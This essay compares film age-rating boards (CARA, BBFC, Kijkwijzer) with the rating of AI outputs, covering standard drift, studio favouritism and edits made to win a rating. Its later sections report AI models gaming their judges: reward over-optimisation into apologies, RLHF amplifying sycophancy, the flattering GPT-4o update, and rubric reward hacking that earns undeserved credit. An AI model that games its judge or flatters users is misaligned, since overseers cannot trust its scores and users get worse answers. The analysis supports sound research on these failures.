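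In R films, the rate stayed level at about two of the 12 segments in an hour. In G and PG films it fell slightly. In PG-13 films it rose from zero in 1985 and 1986 to above the average for R films by 2012. An update, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017), found that PG-13 films were still ahead in 2015.

The size of the increase is less certain. Bushman and colleagues wrote in their summary that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled, while the update says the same finding was that it had "more than doubled". Since the rate was zero in the first two years, any multiple depends on where the analyst starts the trend. The sample also contains only about six PG-13 films a year, so one film full of gunfights can noticeably raise a year's average. A safer claim is that PG-13 films went from having far fewer shootings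 than R films to having at least as many.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that CARA had relaxed its standard. Suppose raters score violence from 0 to 10 and always give a PG-13 to films that score between 4 and 6. One year, eight of the ten PG-13 films score 4 and two score 6, for an average of 4.4. Twenty years later, two score 4 and eight score 6, for an average of 5.6. The average has risen because film-makers have moved towards the top of the category, even though the raters have kept the same standard.

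Between 1985–1987 and 2013–2015, PG-13 films rose from less than a third of the 30 biggest hits to more than half, while R films fell from 40% to 23%. Many of the new hits were superhero films with a lot of shooting and little blood. The head of CARA, the ratings board, told the Associated Press that comic-book violence is less realistic and "neither graphic nor brutal". If CARA's raters had always cared more about blood and pain than about the number of shots, they may have passed all these films at PG-13 without lowering their standard, though parents might still want to know about the guns.

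The Annenberg studies are good evidence that the violence in PG-13 films changed. Nalkur and colleagues also give some reason to think that CARA changed how it treated violent films. But neither study measured what parents wanted at the time, so we can't tell from them whether raters became lax or followed parents who had become more tolerant.

### Whether judges get used to violence

The Annenberg researchers suspected that parents and raters were both becoming desensitised. For *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), Dan Romer and colleagues showed 1,000 American parents six short scenes of violence or sex in random order. After each scene, the parents gave the minimum age at which they thought a child should see the film. Between the first scene and the last, the average age fell from 16.9 to 13.9 for violence and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex.

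Parents who had seen at least 11 films in the previous week ended up setting the minimum viewing age at 12. That is worrying for a ratings board, since Joan Graves averaged about eight films a week for CARA. Romer suggested in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014) that a rater might go from an R to a PG-13 just by watching the same film a second time.

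But the experiment lasted about 20 minutes, and none of the parents was a rater. They may have judged the first scene cautiously because they had nothing to compare it with, then adjusted once they saw the others, whereas a trained rater already has thousands of films to compare with.

The same group's next experiment didn't produce the same fall. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four clips of shootings with the blood and suffering edited out. Some parents saw characters with a good reason to shoot, such as a father rescuing his daughter, while others saw less justified violence. Both groups became more upset with successive clips, whereas emotional numbing would have made them less upset. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2018), parents who saw the unjustified shootings raised the minimum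 viewing age from clip to clip, and those who saw the justified ones kept it about the same.

Parents did, however, find the justified shootings more justified as they saw more of them. This suggests a different kind of drift, in which people still find a scene unpleasant but come to regard it as normal. It would also complicate Valenti's defence, because if films make parents more tolerant and CARA follows the parents, the board can be faithful to public opinion at every step while the films move the standard.

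The 2018 experiment also comes close to the comparison that the Harvard study lacked. All four justified clips came from films that CARA had rated PG-13. Even fairly permissive parents, who had already seen the film and had a 14-year-old, said the right age was about 15. CARA may therefore have been more lenient about bloodless shootings than parents were. However, PG-13 only warns that some material may not suit children under 13, and the next category up is R, for much stronger films. Parents who say "15" might still choose PG-13 if they had to choose between the two.

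### Changing the standard on purpose

The BBFC also changes its standard, but it publishes what it has changed and when. Its current guidelines took effect on 1 May 2024, after the consultation described earlier. The main changes, according to the BBFC and its chief executive, Austin, went in both directions:

| Material | Border | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence that is intense, dark, sadistic or notably bloody | All | A higher rating is more likely |
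| Sex scenes that are long, detailed or rough, or contain nudity | 12A/15 | More likely to get a 15 |
| Some insults, such as "bitch" | PG/12A | May now need a 12A |
| Incidental cannabis use | 12A/15 | More likely to get a 12A |
| Sex references, especially in comedies | 15/18 | More likely to get a 15 |
| A single strong swear word in a trailer | 12A/15 | Sometimes acceptable at 12A |

ITV News' *Film censors to get tougher on violence and sex* gives examples of a stricter standard and a more lenient one. *The Mitchells vs the Machines*, a cartoon about a robot uprising, got a U in 2021 but might now get a PG, because focus groups found it too intense for very young children. A 2024 film about Bob Marley would have been a 15 under the old guidelines but fits a 12A under the new ones, partly because of cannabis's place in 1960s and 1970s Jamaica.

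A researcher who compared 12A films from 2023 and 2025 would probably find fewer long sex scenes and more cannabis, and could confirm from the BBFC's guidelines that it intended both changes. CARA also changed how it treats the F-word combined with "mother", but it didn't write the change down, so she couldn't look up whether it was intended.

A published revision doesn't rule out drift, though. Examiners told to be "slightly more restrictive" about violence might become much more restrictive over the next four years without any change to the guidelines.

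### Old films under new guidelines

When a distributor resubmits an old film, the BBFC rates it by the current guidelines. The same film can therefore get a different rating, which makes resubmission a natural experiment.

The best-known case is *Mary Poppins*, which the BBFC rated U in 1964 and again in 2013. In February 2024, before the film's 60th anniversary release, the board raised the rating to PG because an elderly admiral twice uses "Hottentots", an outdated and insulting name for the Khoikhoi people of southern Africa. According to the minutes of the BBFC's senior classifiers, discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable at U unless the film clearly disapproves of it, and no character in *Mary Poppins* objects to the word.

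This decision came more than two months before the 2024 guidelines took effect, though newspapers often mentioned the two together. Examiners had already noticed the word in 2013. The film's entry on the board's website, BBFC's *Mary Poppins*, includes the notes from that year, which describe the admiral's language in almost the same words as the 2024 notes. But in 2013 the board concluded that the film contained "no material likely to offend or harm".

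So the examiners saw the same thing and judged it differently. They made the 2013 decision under the 2009 guidelines and the 2024 decision under the 2019 guidelines. The change could have come from new wording, or from examiners taking similar wording more seriously. The entry gives the dates of the decisions but not the guidelines that applied, so a reader has to find both documents to tell which it was.

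In *Goldfinger*, James Bond overpowers a woman called Pussy Galore in a barn and kisses her while she resists. Participants in the 2023 consultation regarded this as sexual assault. They also thought the violence in *From Russia with Love* was too prolonged and intense. According to The Press and Journal, Austin told reporters that both films would move from PG to 12A if a distributor re-released them.

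The reclassification of *Goldfinger* is still a forecast. It was already under way according to a picture caption on the ITV story, but the most recent decision on the BBFC's *Goldfinger* page for the film itself is from 2004. The 2004 notes list men and women "kissing and embracing", with no reference to force. The verdict on *Mary Poppins* changed without any change to the description, but reclassifying *Goldfinger* would require a new description too. A researcher therefore can't treat old content notes as a neutral record of what a film contains.

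It also means that a streaming service can list a film rated PG in 2004 beside one rated PG this year, though the board no longer thinks the two ratings mean the same thing.

The board did re-rate a different Bond film, raising *Diamonds Are Forever* from PG to 12 in 2012. The main reason was that Bond tears off a woman's bikini top and throttles her with it, according to a letter from the board quoted in *Bond Reclassified* (2012) on the fan site MI6-HQ. The BBFC's *Classifying content during COVID-19* (2021) reports that *The Karate Kid* fell from 15 to 12A in 2020, while *Rocky* rose from PG to 12A and *The Empire Strikes Back* from U to PG.

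These cases show that the British standard has moved both ways, but not by how much. Distributors choose which films to resubmit, and only one in 23 of the films the board classified in 2020 were resubmissions. Journalists mostly report the ratings that changed. Examiners watching *Rocky* also know that it is an old film with an old rating, which may affect their judgment.

### Testing with repeated items

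A board could get much better evidence by choosing the old material itself and not telling examiners which items are old. The figures in the example below are invented.

In 2020 a board rates 100 episodes of little-known television series that lie near the border between 12 and 15. It gives 40 of them a 15. It also has a representative sample of parents watch the episodes, a few each, and on average 41% want a 15. In 2026 the board puts the same episodes into examiners' ordinary work, unmarked, and surveys a new sample of parents with the same questions. The results could look like any of these:

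| Episodes that examiners rate 15 | Parents who want a 15 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 → 28 | 41% → 40% | Examiners have become laxer |
| 40 → 28 | 41% → 29% | Examiners have followed the public |
| 40 → 40 | 41% → 29% | The public has moved and examiners haven't |
| 40 → 39 | 41% → 40% | Neither has moved much |

If the standard has neither changed nor slipped but new 12-rated series still seem to have stronger content than old ones, either programme-makers have changed what they make or someone has changed how they measure the strength of the content. Having the same coders score old and new episodes in mixed order would help to show which.

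The board should also look at individual episodes. A fall from 40 to 28 might mean that 15 episodes went down and three went up. If examiners were simply inconsistent, changes in each direction would be about equally likely, and a split as uneven as 15 to three would occur less than 1% of the time. If nine had gone down and nine up, the total would still be 40, and the problem would be reliability rather than drift.

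The board should choose episodes to retest by their content, and include some on both sides of the border between 12 and 15. If it retests only episodes that got a 15, some of them will have got that rating because they happened to be assigned to a strict pair of examiners. Different examiners will give some of these a 12, so examiners will seem to have become less strict even if they haven't.

If the guidelines have been revised, the board could give the old episodes to two groups of examiners in 2026, one using the old guidelines and the other the new ones. Suppose 40 episodes were originally rated 15, and the first group now gives that rating to 34 and the second to 46. The examiners have slipped by six episodes, and the new wording has added 12. Comparing only the 40 with the 46 would hide the slip and make the revision's effect look half as large as it was.

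Examiners may struggle to apply old guidelines they have been told to stop using, so the board will only be able to separate the effect of new guidelines from examiner drift roughly. The board also has to know which version of the guidelines each old rating was based on. Recording the version number with every decision takes almost no effort and would have made the change in *Mary Poppins*'s rating easier to explain.

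The main expense is the survey, and a board that didn't ask parents about the episodes in 2020 can't go back and get their views from that time. It can still find out whether its current ratings match what parents think now, which matters more to a family choosing what to watch than whether the examiners have changed.

### Raters who learn as they go

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shreya Shankar, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Björn Hartmann and colleagues, gives direct evidence that people's criteria change while they judge AI outputs. The researchers built a tool that helps people write criteria for a model's outputs and check whether an AI judge applies those criteria as they would, then watched nine professionals use it. Some added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had.

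People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. A rater who has never seen a model invent a quotation may not think to penalise one until the fortieth answer, by which time she may have passed several. Her later labels are probably better than her earlier ones, but they follow a different standard. The study had only nine participants, enough to show that this happens but not how often.

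Order can affect judgments in simpler tasks too. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman, Bolei Ma and colleagues found that people labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language judged a tweet differently depending on where it came in the sequence. If every rater sees the items in the same order, this effect will look like a difference between the items. Shuffling the order for each rater spreads the effect across the items but doesn't remove it.

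Some developers now change the criteria deliberately during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), by MohammadHossein Rezaei, Robert Vacareanu, Zihao Wang and colleagues, describes a system that repeatedly compares the model's new answers with those of a reference model and adds criteria for the differences it finds. This can catch bad habits that the original rubric's writers didn't foresee, such as the lecture on responsible parenting that came with the advice about paracetamol. Models trained this way did up to 8% better than models trained with fixed rubrics. However, because the criteria change, scores from the first and last days of training don't measure the same thing.

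The repeat-item test is much easier to run with people who rate AI answers than at a film board. Raters are less likely to recognise an old answer about tax returns than film examiners are to recognise *Mary Poppins*, so a developer can mix 200 old answers into a week's work unnoticed. In an invented example, raters gave those answers an average of 5.5 out of 7 last year and give them 4.6 now. They have become stricter, perhaps because newer models have raised their expectations. A new model that scores 5.5 now is therefore better than the old one, even though the scores are the same.

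### Replacing an AI judge

An AI judge doesn't grow used to violence over time, but its developer can replace it overnight. In an early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. The March version correctly answered 84% of the questions about whether a number was prime, and the June version 51%.

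The first draft of that study reported a fall from 98% to 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the test mostly measured each version's default answer. The model had changed, but the poor choice of test items made it look as if it had lost a skill. A developer who checks a new judge only on harmful answers could make the same mistake, because a judge that labelled every answer harmful would get a perfect score.

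One judge can also apply the same document much more strictly than another. In Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' test of the Model Spec, switching the judge from o3 to Claude would have raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for the same answers. Those judges came from rival companies, so successive versions of one model may differ less, but a developer has to measure that.

Keeping the old answers and having both judges score them shows how much of a change in the pass rate comes from the judge rather than the model. In an invented example, the old judge passed 70% of the answers from last year's model, and the new judge passes 82% of the answers from this year's. If the new judge passes 80% of last year's answers, ten of the 12 points of apparent improvement come from the change of judge.

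The developer should compare the two judges subject by subject rather than subtract ten points from every score, because the new judge might be far more lenient about medical advice and slightly stricter about jokes. The comparison can't show which judge is right, so people also have to read some of the answers on which the two disagree. The developer should do all this while the old judge is still available, since companies eventually withdraw old models.

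### Mixing labels from different guidelines

Drift is most harmful when developers mix old and new labels in the same training set. In the earlier example of the woman locked out of her flat, suppose the developer first told raters to prefer a refusal whenever a user asks about picking locks. The developer then revised the guidelines, telling raters to prefer a helpful answer unless there are signs of a burglary. Under each version, raters follow the guidelines 90% of the time.

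The developer has 700 comparisons of such answers from the first version and 300 from the second. Across all 1,000, raters preferred the refusal 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Under the formula given earlier, the reward model will score the refusal ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.7, above the helpful answer, even though the developer has changed its policy. Trained on the new labels alone, it would score the helpful answer about 2.2 above the refusal.

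The mixture also makes the raters look inconsistent. Two raters who use the same version will agree 82% of the time, but two labels picked at random from the whole set will agree only 55% of the time. Someone who didn't know about the two versions might blame the low agreement on careless raters or a deep moral disagreement about locks.

If the answers changed along with the guidelines, the reward model can learn a rule that appears in neither version. For example, raters may have applied the first version to short answers from an old model and the second to long answers from a new one. The reward model's input includes the answers but not the guidelines, so it may learn to prefer refusals among short answers and help among long ones.

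If every label records its guideline version, the developer can handle a revision without relabeling everything. Most labels will be unaffected, because a new rule about locks doesn't change which of two lasagne recipes is better. The developer can find the comparisons the revision affects, have raters judge them again, and keep the rest. If there are too many to redo, it can drop the affected labels, or train the reward model with each label's version as an input and score new answers under the latest version. A developer that revises its guidelines as often as OpenAI does could easily have labels from several versions in one training set.

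## Resisting pressure from those being rated

A board's standard can drift unintentionally, but film companies often want a milder rating. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2010) reports that, in a sample of 2,404 films, those rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more in cinemas than those rated R. Some of that gap probably comes from other differences between the films, but an R also keeps out children who would have bought tickets. A company can try to influence the judges or edit the film until it just qualifies for the rating it wants.

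AI models don't lobby their raters. But training changes a model until its answers score well, whether or not they deserve to.

### Do big studios get milder ratings?

CARA belongs to the big studios' trade association, so independent film-makers have long suspected it of favouring the studios. In *The Ratings Game* (2011), David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson tested this by comparing films with similar amounts of sex and violence, as scored by the review service Kids-in-Mind.

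Films from the association's members got milder ratings than independent films with the same level of content, as did films whose producers and directors were well established in the industry. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?* reports that big-studio films on the border between PG-13 and R were 26% less likely to get an R, which makes an independent film about 1.35 times as likely to get one. Sorenson told the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business that an independent film with a Kids-in-Mind score of 12, a moderate level of sex and violence, "might be twice as likely" to get an R. The size of the advantage therefore seems to depend on which films are compared.

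The researchers suggested three explanations. Studios may put pressure on raters, or a famous name may make raters see a film more favourably. Raters may also typecast directors, since those who had made R-rated films before got stricter ratings for the same content.

Studios may also know the rules better. Two comedies could have the same Kids-in-Mind score even though one has a single F-word and a lot of milder swearing, while the other has two F-words and little else. CARA's rule normally gives an R only to the comedy with two. A studio that has submitted hundreds of films knows to cut the second F-word, but a first-time director may not. The resulting difference in ratings would appear in the study as a studio advantage, even if the raters had treated both films fairly.

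This explanation doesn't fit the typecasting result very well, because directors who have made several R-rated films have plenty of experience with CARA. Researchers could test it by comparing swearing with violence. If studios benefit mainly from knowing the rules, their advantage should be larger for swearing, where they can count the words, than for violence, where CARA sets no numerical limit.

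Studios may also have learned some of the rules from CARA itself. Matt Stone, co-creator of *South Park*, said that CARA gave his independent comedy *Orgazmo* an NC-17 and refused to explain why. When his *South Park* film for Paramount got an NC-17, the board told him exactly what to change to get an R, according to the Capital Research Center. This is one film-maker's account of two films, but if CARA often did this, studios knew the rules better partly because it favoured them.

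### What the documentary changed

Stone told this story in *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, the 2006 documentary that identified some of CARA's anonymous raters. Its director, Kirby Dick, also accused CARA of treating sex more harshly than violence, and gay sex more harshly than straight sex.

The National Catholic Register found CARA's usual defence, that it reflects parents' standards and doesn't set them, "eminently reasonable" on both points. CARA's survey of parents, described earlier, supports that defence on sex and violence. But the defence can't justify an advantage for studios, since parents have no reason to want a milder rating for a film just because Warner Brothers distributed it.

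In January 2007 the association was preparing to announce changes at the Sundance Film Festival, according to Drees (2007), in *MPAA To Clarify Ratings System*. CinemaBlend's *Documentary Forces MPAA To Make Changes* lists several of them:

- Film-makers could cite similar scenes from other films when they appealed.
- Raters would formally have to leave once their children had grown up.
- CARA would formalise its training for raters.
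- The appeals board would gain members from outside the studios' and cinema owners' associations.

The association's head, Dan Glickman, admitted the documentary had shown that the association could have done more to explain the system. Dick wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "almost entirely cosmetic", though he accepted that they would fix two absurd practices, using raters with grown-up children and banning the citing of other films.

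"Cosmetic" seems too harsh for the change to appeals. An independent director who believes that CARA favours studios can now cite a studio film that has a similar scene and a milder rating. But none of the listed changes would show whether raters still favour studios. Researchers could find out by repeating the 2011 study on films released since the changes.

CARA's procedure may still help companies that submit films often. Under the Motion Picture Association's 2020 rules, the senior raters also deal with each film-maker's representative. A studio can therefore get to know them over dozens of films, an advantage that a first-time director doesn't have. CARA could reduce this advantage by having someone who doesn't vote on the film speak to the film-maker.

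### Coders who rate their employers' films

American raters don't work for the studios. Dutch coders have a more direct conflict of interest, because rating a film 12 instead of 16 can let a coder's own channel show it earlier.

The Kijkwijzer questionnaire provides some protection, because a coder who wants a lower rating has to give a false answer about something on screen. If she reports no serious injury when a man is lying unconscious in a pool of blood, anyone can check her answer against the film. She has more freedom if the man has a swollen face and a limp, because she can honestly wonder whether he was "badly beaten up".

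Companies also risk a fine, but the complaints committee imposed 12 fines from 2015 to 2018, against about 25,000 ratings. If 7% of those ratings were wrong, as in the 2018 cinema audit, there was about one fine for every 150 errors. Even if every fine had been the maximum of €75,000, the average cost would have been about €500 per error. A channel could easily gain more than that by showing a popular film two hours earlier.

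That average probably understates the risk a cheater takes. Most errors are presumably honest, and the committee punishes companies that won't cooperate, not every coder who misjudges an injury. A blatantly false answer about a famous film would also attract more attention than an ordinary slip. NICAM could look for cheating by checking whether errors raise or lower ratings. Honest mistakes should do some of each, while cheating would mostly lower ratings, especially from 16 to 12 for films that a channel wants to show before ten.

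Leenders and Eliashberg (2006) found no clear sign that industry involvement makes film ratings more lenient, although they had expected it to. Their paper, *Antecedents and Consequences of Third-Party Products Evaluation Systems*, compared how boards in eight countries rated mainstream films from the late 1990s. The United States, where the industry runs the rating system, had the strictest ratings, with an average minimum age of 14.1, compared with 1.6 in France.

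This is weak evidence about Dutch coders, because the Netherlands wasn't in the sample and eight countries are too few to separate the effect of a board's structure from that of national culture. It also doesn't contradict the evidence of a studio advantage in America, since a board can be strict on average and still be stricter with independents.

### Cutting *The Hunger Games*

Film-makers can also change the film instead of pressing the judges. In January 2012 a distributor showed the BBFC an unfinished version of the first *Hunger Games* film, in which a dictatorship forces children to kill each other on television. The distributor wanted a 12A because the novel was very popular with 11- to 14-year-olds.

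The BBFC thought the theme would be acceptable for viewers aged 12 to 14, but some scenes drew too much attention to blood and injuries, so it offered a 15 without cuts. To get a 12A, the distributor removed six to eight seconds and digitally altered about 14 more to hide blood and wounds. When the distributor formally submitted the film in February, the BBFC required changes to about seven more seconds, including some shots the distributor had already toned down. The film got its 12A in March. A DVD version that restored much of the missing material got a 15.

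The guidelines at the time said a 12A should have "no emphasis on injuries or blood", and the edited film followed that wording. The cuts helped if the rule is meant to spare 12-year-olds upsetting sights, but they may have made the film worse if it is meant to stop children from thinking violence is harmless, because a stabbing looks less terrible without a wound. Some of the 43 people who complained about the film objected to the cuts, and young fans of the book thought the cuts would sanitise the violence.

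The BBFC put that question to its panel of experts on children's welfare and development, who watched the 12A version and the cut material in July. The panel thought the remaining violence was unpleasant enough to convey the horror of the situation. The BBFC had chosen the panel and already issued the rating, so the check wasn't fully independent. But the BBFC had accepted the theme before any cuts, which left the blood as the main obstacle. The edited film therefore seems to have satisfied the rule's purpose as well as its wording.

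If hundreds of action films keep the shootings and remove the blood, each may deserve its rating, but a teenager who watches them all will see a great deal of killing with few visible consequences. Such edits may partly explain the rise in gun violence in PG-13 films.

Distributors still cut films to get a particular rating. In 2024 the distributor of the Indian action comedy *A.R.M* removed a violent scene to get a 12A, according to Melon Farmers, a website that tracks film cuts.

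### How training exploits a weak judge

*The Hunger Games* went before the BBFC three times, while an AI model in training has its answers scored many thousands of times. If the reward model has a weakness, training will tend to produce answers that exploit it, though nobody intends this. Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation, where the scores keep rising while the quality they are supposed to measure falls.

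*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one question. Suppose a woman asks why her bread didn't rise. The reward model's score depends 60% on an answer's true quality and 40% on a superficial feature, here how apologetic the answer sounds.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
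| The yeast was probably dead, and here is how to test it | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| A vague list of baking tips | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| A long apology with hardly any advice | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At first the reward model seems to work, because it ranks the two common answers correctly. A developer who read 20 random answers would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no apologies (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

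The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grows, the average results change like this:

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four answers, the advice about yeast usually wins, so the woman gets better help than she would without the reward model. With 100, there is an 87% chance that at least one is an apology, and the apology always wins. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the system was still improving.

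Training adjusts the model instead of picking from a batch, but it can go wrong in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model was rewarded for apologising and kept doing it until the training collapsed.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that also found this rise and fall. The researchers replaced human raters with a fixed model so they could measure "true" quality throughout. Quality improved at first as the language model moved away from its starting point, then declined. Human raters are less consistent than a fixed model, so the decline might begin at a different point with them.

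Flaws in a reward model have this effect when they favour a particular kind of answer, such as apologies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that gives every answer the same number of extra points still ranks them correctly, so choosing the top answer does no harm.

Developers can collect new judgements of the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Raters would then see the apologies and mark them down. According to the research survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

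### How a slight preference becomes flattery

Raters' own preferences can cause the same problem. Suppose a man tells a model that he thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Some raters may prefer an answer that agrees with him because it seems friendlier, or because they have made the same mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify such a preference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method described at the start.)

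In an idealised version of that training, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

p(y) × e^(β r(y)),

where p(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its score, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the man. The reward model will then score it ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, above the correction. If the model agreed with him 20% of the time before training, it will do so 23% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 10 and 93% when β is 20. The raters were almost evenly divided, but strong training turns their slight preference into a habit.

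Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got a higher average score than the correcting ones.

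They then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers produced more flattery on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. Stronger training can therefore also make a model more honest, if its judges reward honesty.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points when an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer only hints at it. If the detector misses hints, training may teach the model to flatter people more subtly.

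OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, described earlier, shows how such a problem can get past a company's checks. Users' clicks had helped to train the model. Before release, the company also tested the update on a small group of users and looked at their clicks, their preferences and how much they used the model. If people like flattery, both the training and the test will favour it. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery, but the company had no specific test for it before release.

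The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem, so users' feedback clicks may explain only part of it. It promised to block future releases over similar problems even when user tests look good.

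### Meeting the criteria but giving worse answers

Rubrics make it harder for a model to win points on style alone, but it can still exploit a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and science questions. In each training run, either a weak, cheap AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) scored the model's answers against a rubric for each question.

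At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had just learned to satisfy, according to the training judge. They then asked three more advanced models from different companies whether the answers really met them. This table shows the share of new credits, weighted by points, that all three rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
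| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's new points were therefore undeserved. The model's results on HealthBench, the separate medical test, peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of the improvement. The weak judge's scores didn't show this decline, since they rose almost to the end.

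The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit for a partial answer, assumed the model had said something it hadn't, or accepted a point that was only loosely related. For example, if a criterion asked for a drug's dose and the maximum per day, a judge might give the points for the dose alone. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

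The three advanced models were also AI judges and could share some blind spots with the training judge, but they agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other. The researchers counted a credit as undeserved only if all three models rejected it, so the true share of undeserved credits may be higher.

Training with a stronger judge didn't solve everything. AI judges using the rubrics preferred the model's answers from after this training, but judges who saw the answers without the rubrics preferred those from before. The model had learned to satisfy the rubrics' wording at the expense of their purpose. Its answers covered more of the required points but had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

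This is more likely in AI training than at a film board because the model gets more practice. In the medical runs, it worked through 12,519 questions five times, which gave it more than 60,000 chances to learn what the judge would accept. A director can make only a few new cuts before the release date, and has reason to stop because each cut may spoil the film. The BBFC's examiners can also notice that an edited scene follows the guidelines but is still too cruel for a 12-year-old, while an AI judge that can only tick off criteria cannot record that objection.

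The BBFC's expert panel considered the whole of *The Hunger Games*, not just whether it met the guidelines on blood. A developer can run a similar check by regularly asking people who haven't seen the rubrics to compare the model's new answers with its old ones. If they no longer prefer the new answers, the developer can stop the training.

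## Rating more than people can watch: company raters, software and AI

Checks like these take people's time, and film boards already have more to rate than their examiners can watch. The Dutch left the viewing to companies, which appeals because it can keep costs down. Mulder and colleagues report that NICAM's average cost per rating fell from €139 in 2015 to €91 in 2018, while the number of ratings rose by 53%. NICAM therefore spent about €735,000 in each of those years, but handled roughly 2,800 more ratings in 2018.

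It could do this because about 300 coders at broadcasters, distributors and other companies watched the productions. NICAM's €91 presumably doesn't include their wages, so the companies bear much of the cost.

Other boards have divided the work differently. The table's Australian entries come mainly from Australian Classification's *Industry classifications*. The German entry comes from *All information and services at a glance*, a guide by FSK, the German film industry's rating body.

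| Arrangement | Who decides the rating | What others check | What happens on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix and Prime Video (UK) | The company, using the BBFC's guidelines | The BBFC audits some of the ratings | The BBFC's announcements don't say |
| Approved tools (Australia) | Software, or a person using it | The Classification Board checks selected decisions | The Board can revoke the decision |
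| Accredited classifiers (Australia) | A trained person the government has approved | Officials look into complaints | Officials reply in writing to whoever complained |
| FSK Classification Tool (Germany) | Software, using answers from FSK or company staff | A state representative must approve every result | The representative can withhold approval |
| HBO Max catalogue (UK) | BBFC officers | Officers review the scenes that AI flags | Officers can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a missed scene |

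### Streaming companies as raters

Netflix's arrangement with the BBFC began as a trial, announced in March 2019 (BBFC, 2019). Netflix staff tagged violence, sex scenes and swearing by hand, and an algorithm developed with the BBFC turned the tags into a rating, according to BBC News' *Netflix to continue with BBFC age ratings after successful trial*. Like Kijkwijzer, the system separates describing a film from deciding who should see it. The BBFC audits some of the titles every month, and the agreement runs until at least late 2028.

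Prime Video began producing its own BBFC ratings on 1 July 2025, after a 12-month pilot. It started with Amazon's own and exclusive titles and keeps the existing rating for anything the BBFC has already classified, according to the BBFC (2025). The BBFC trains Prime Video's staff and audits their ratings.

A streaming service has less reason than a cinema distributor to want a lenient rating, because it doesn't have to turn away viewers under 15 when a title is rated 15. But parents can set Netflix to show only titles up to a certain age category. If a series that deserves a 15 gets a 12, it will pass a filter set at 12, and the parents may not find out.

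Most of the evidence the BBFC gives for the Netflix partnership comes from a survey of parents. Of those who remembered seeing the BBFC's symbols on Netflix, 96% found them helpful, and 77% of parents were more confident in Netflix's ratings because of the partnership. These figures show that parents trust the arrangement, but they don't show whether Netflix's ratings are right. Parents who trust a rating because of the BBFC are relying on its audits, but the BBFC didn't say in its announcement how many titles it audits or how often it disagrees with Netflix.

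The British government hadn't assessed these partnerships by July 2025, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Twycross, 2025, *Streaming*). Ofcom, the media regulator, now has a legal duty to assess whether streaming services protect audiences adequately, so it could ask for the audit results. Australian officials showed that such results can be published when they listed Netflix's rating and the Board's for every title in their 2018 sample.

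### Licensed people and approved software

Australia has approved four classification tools. One is for online and mobile games, and the others belong to Netflix, Amazon and Spherex, a company that sells ratings software. A tool can be a questionnaire or a computer program, and the official definition allows either a person or an AI to use it. Companies can also use an accredited classifier, who must complete training and apply the same criteria as the Board.

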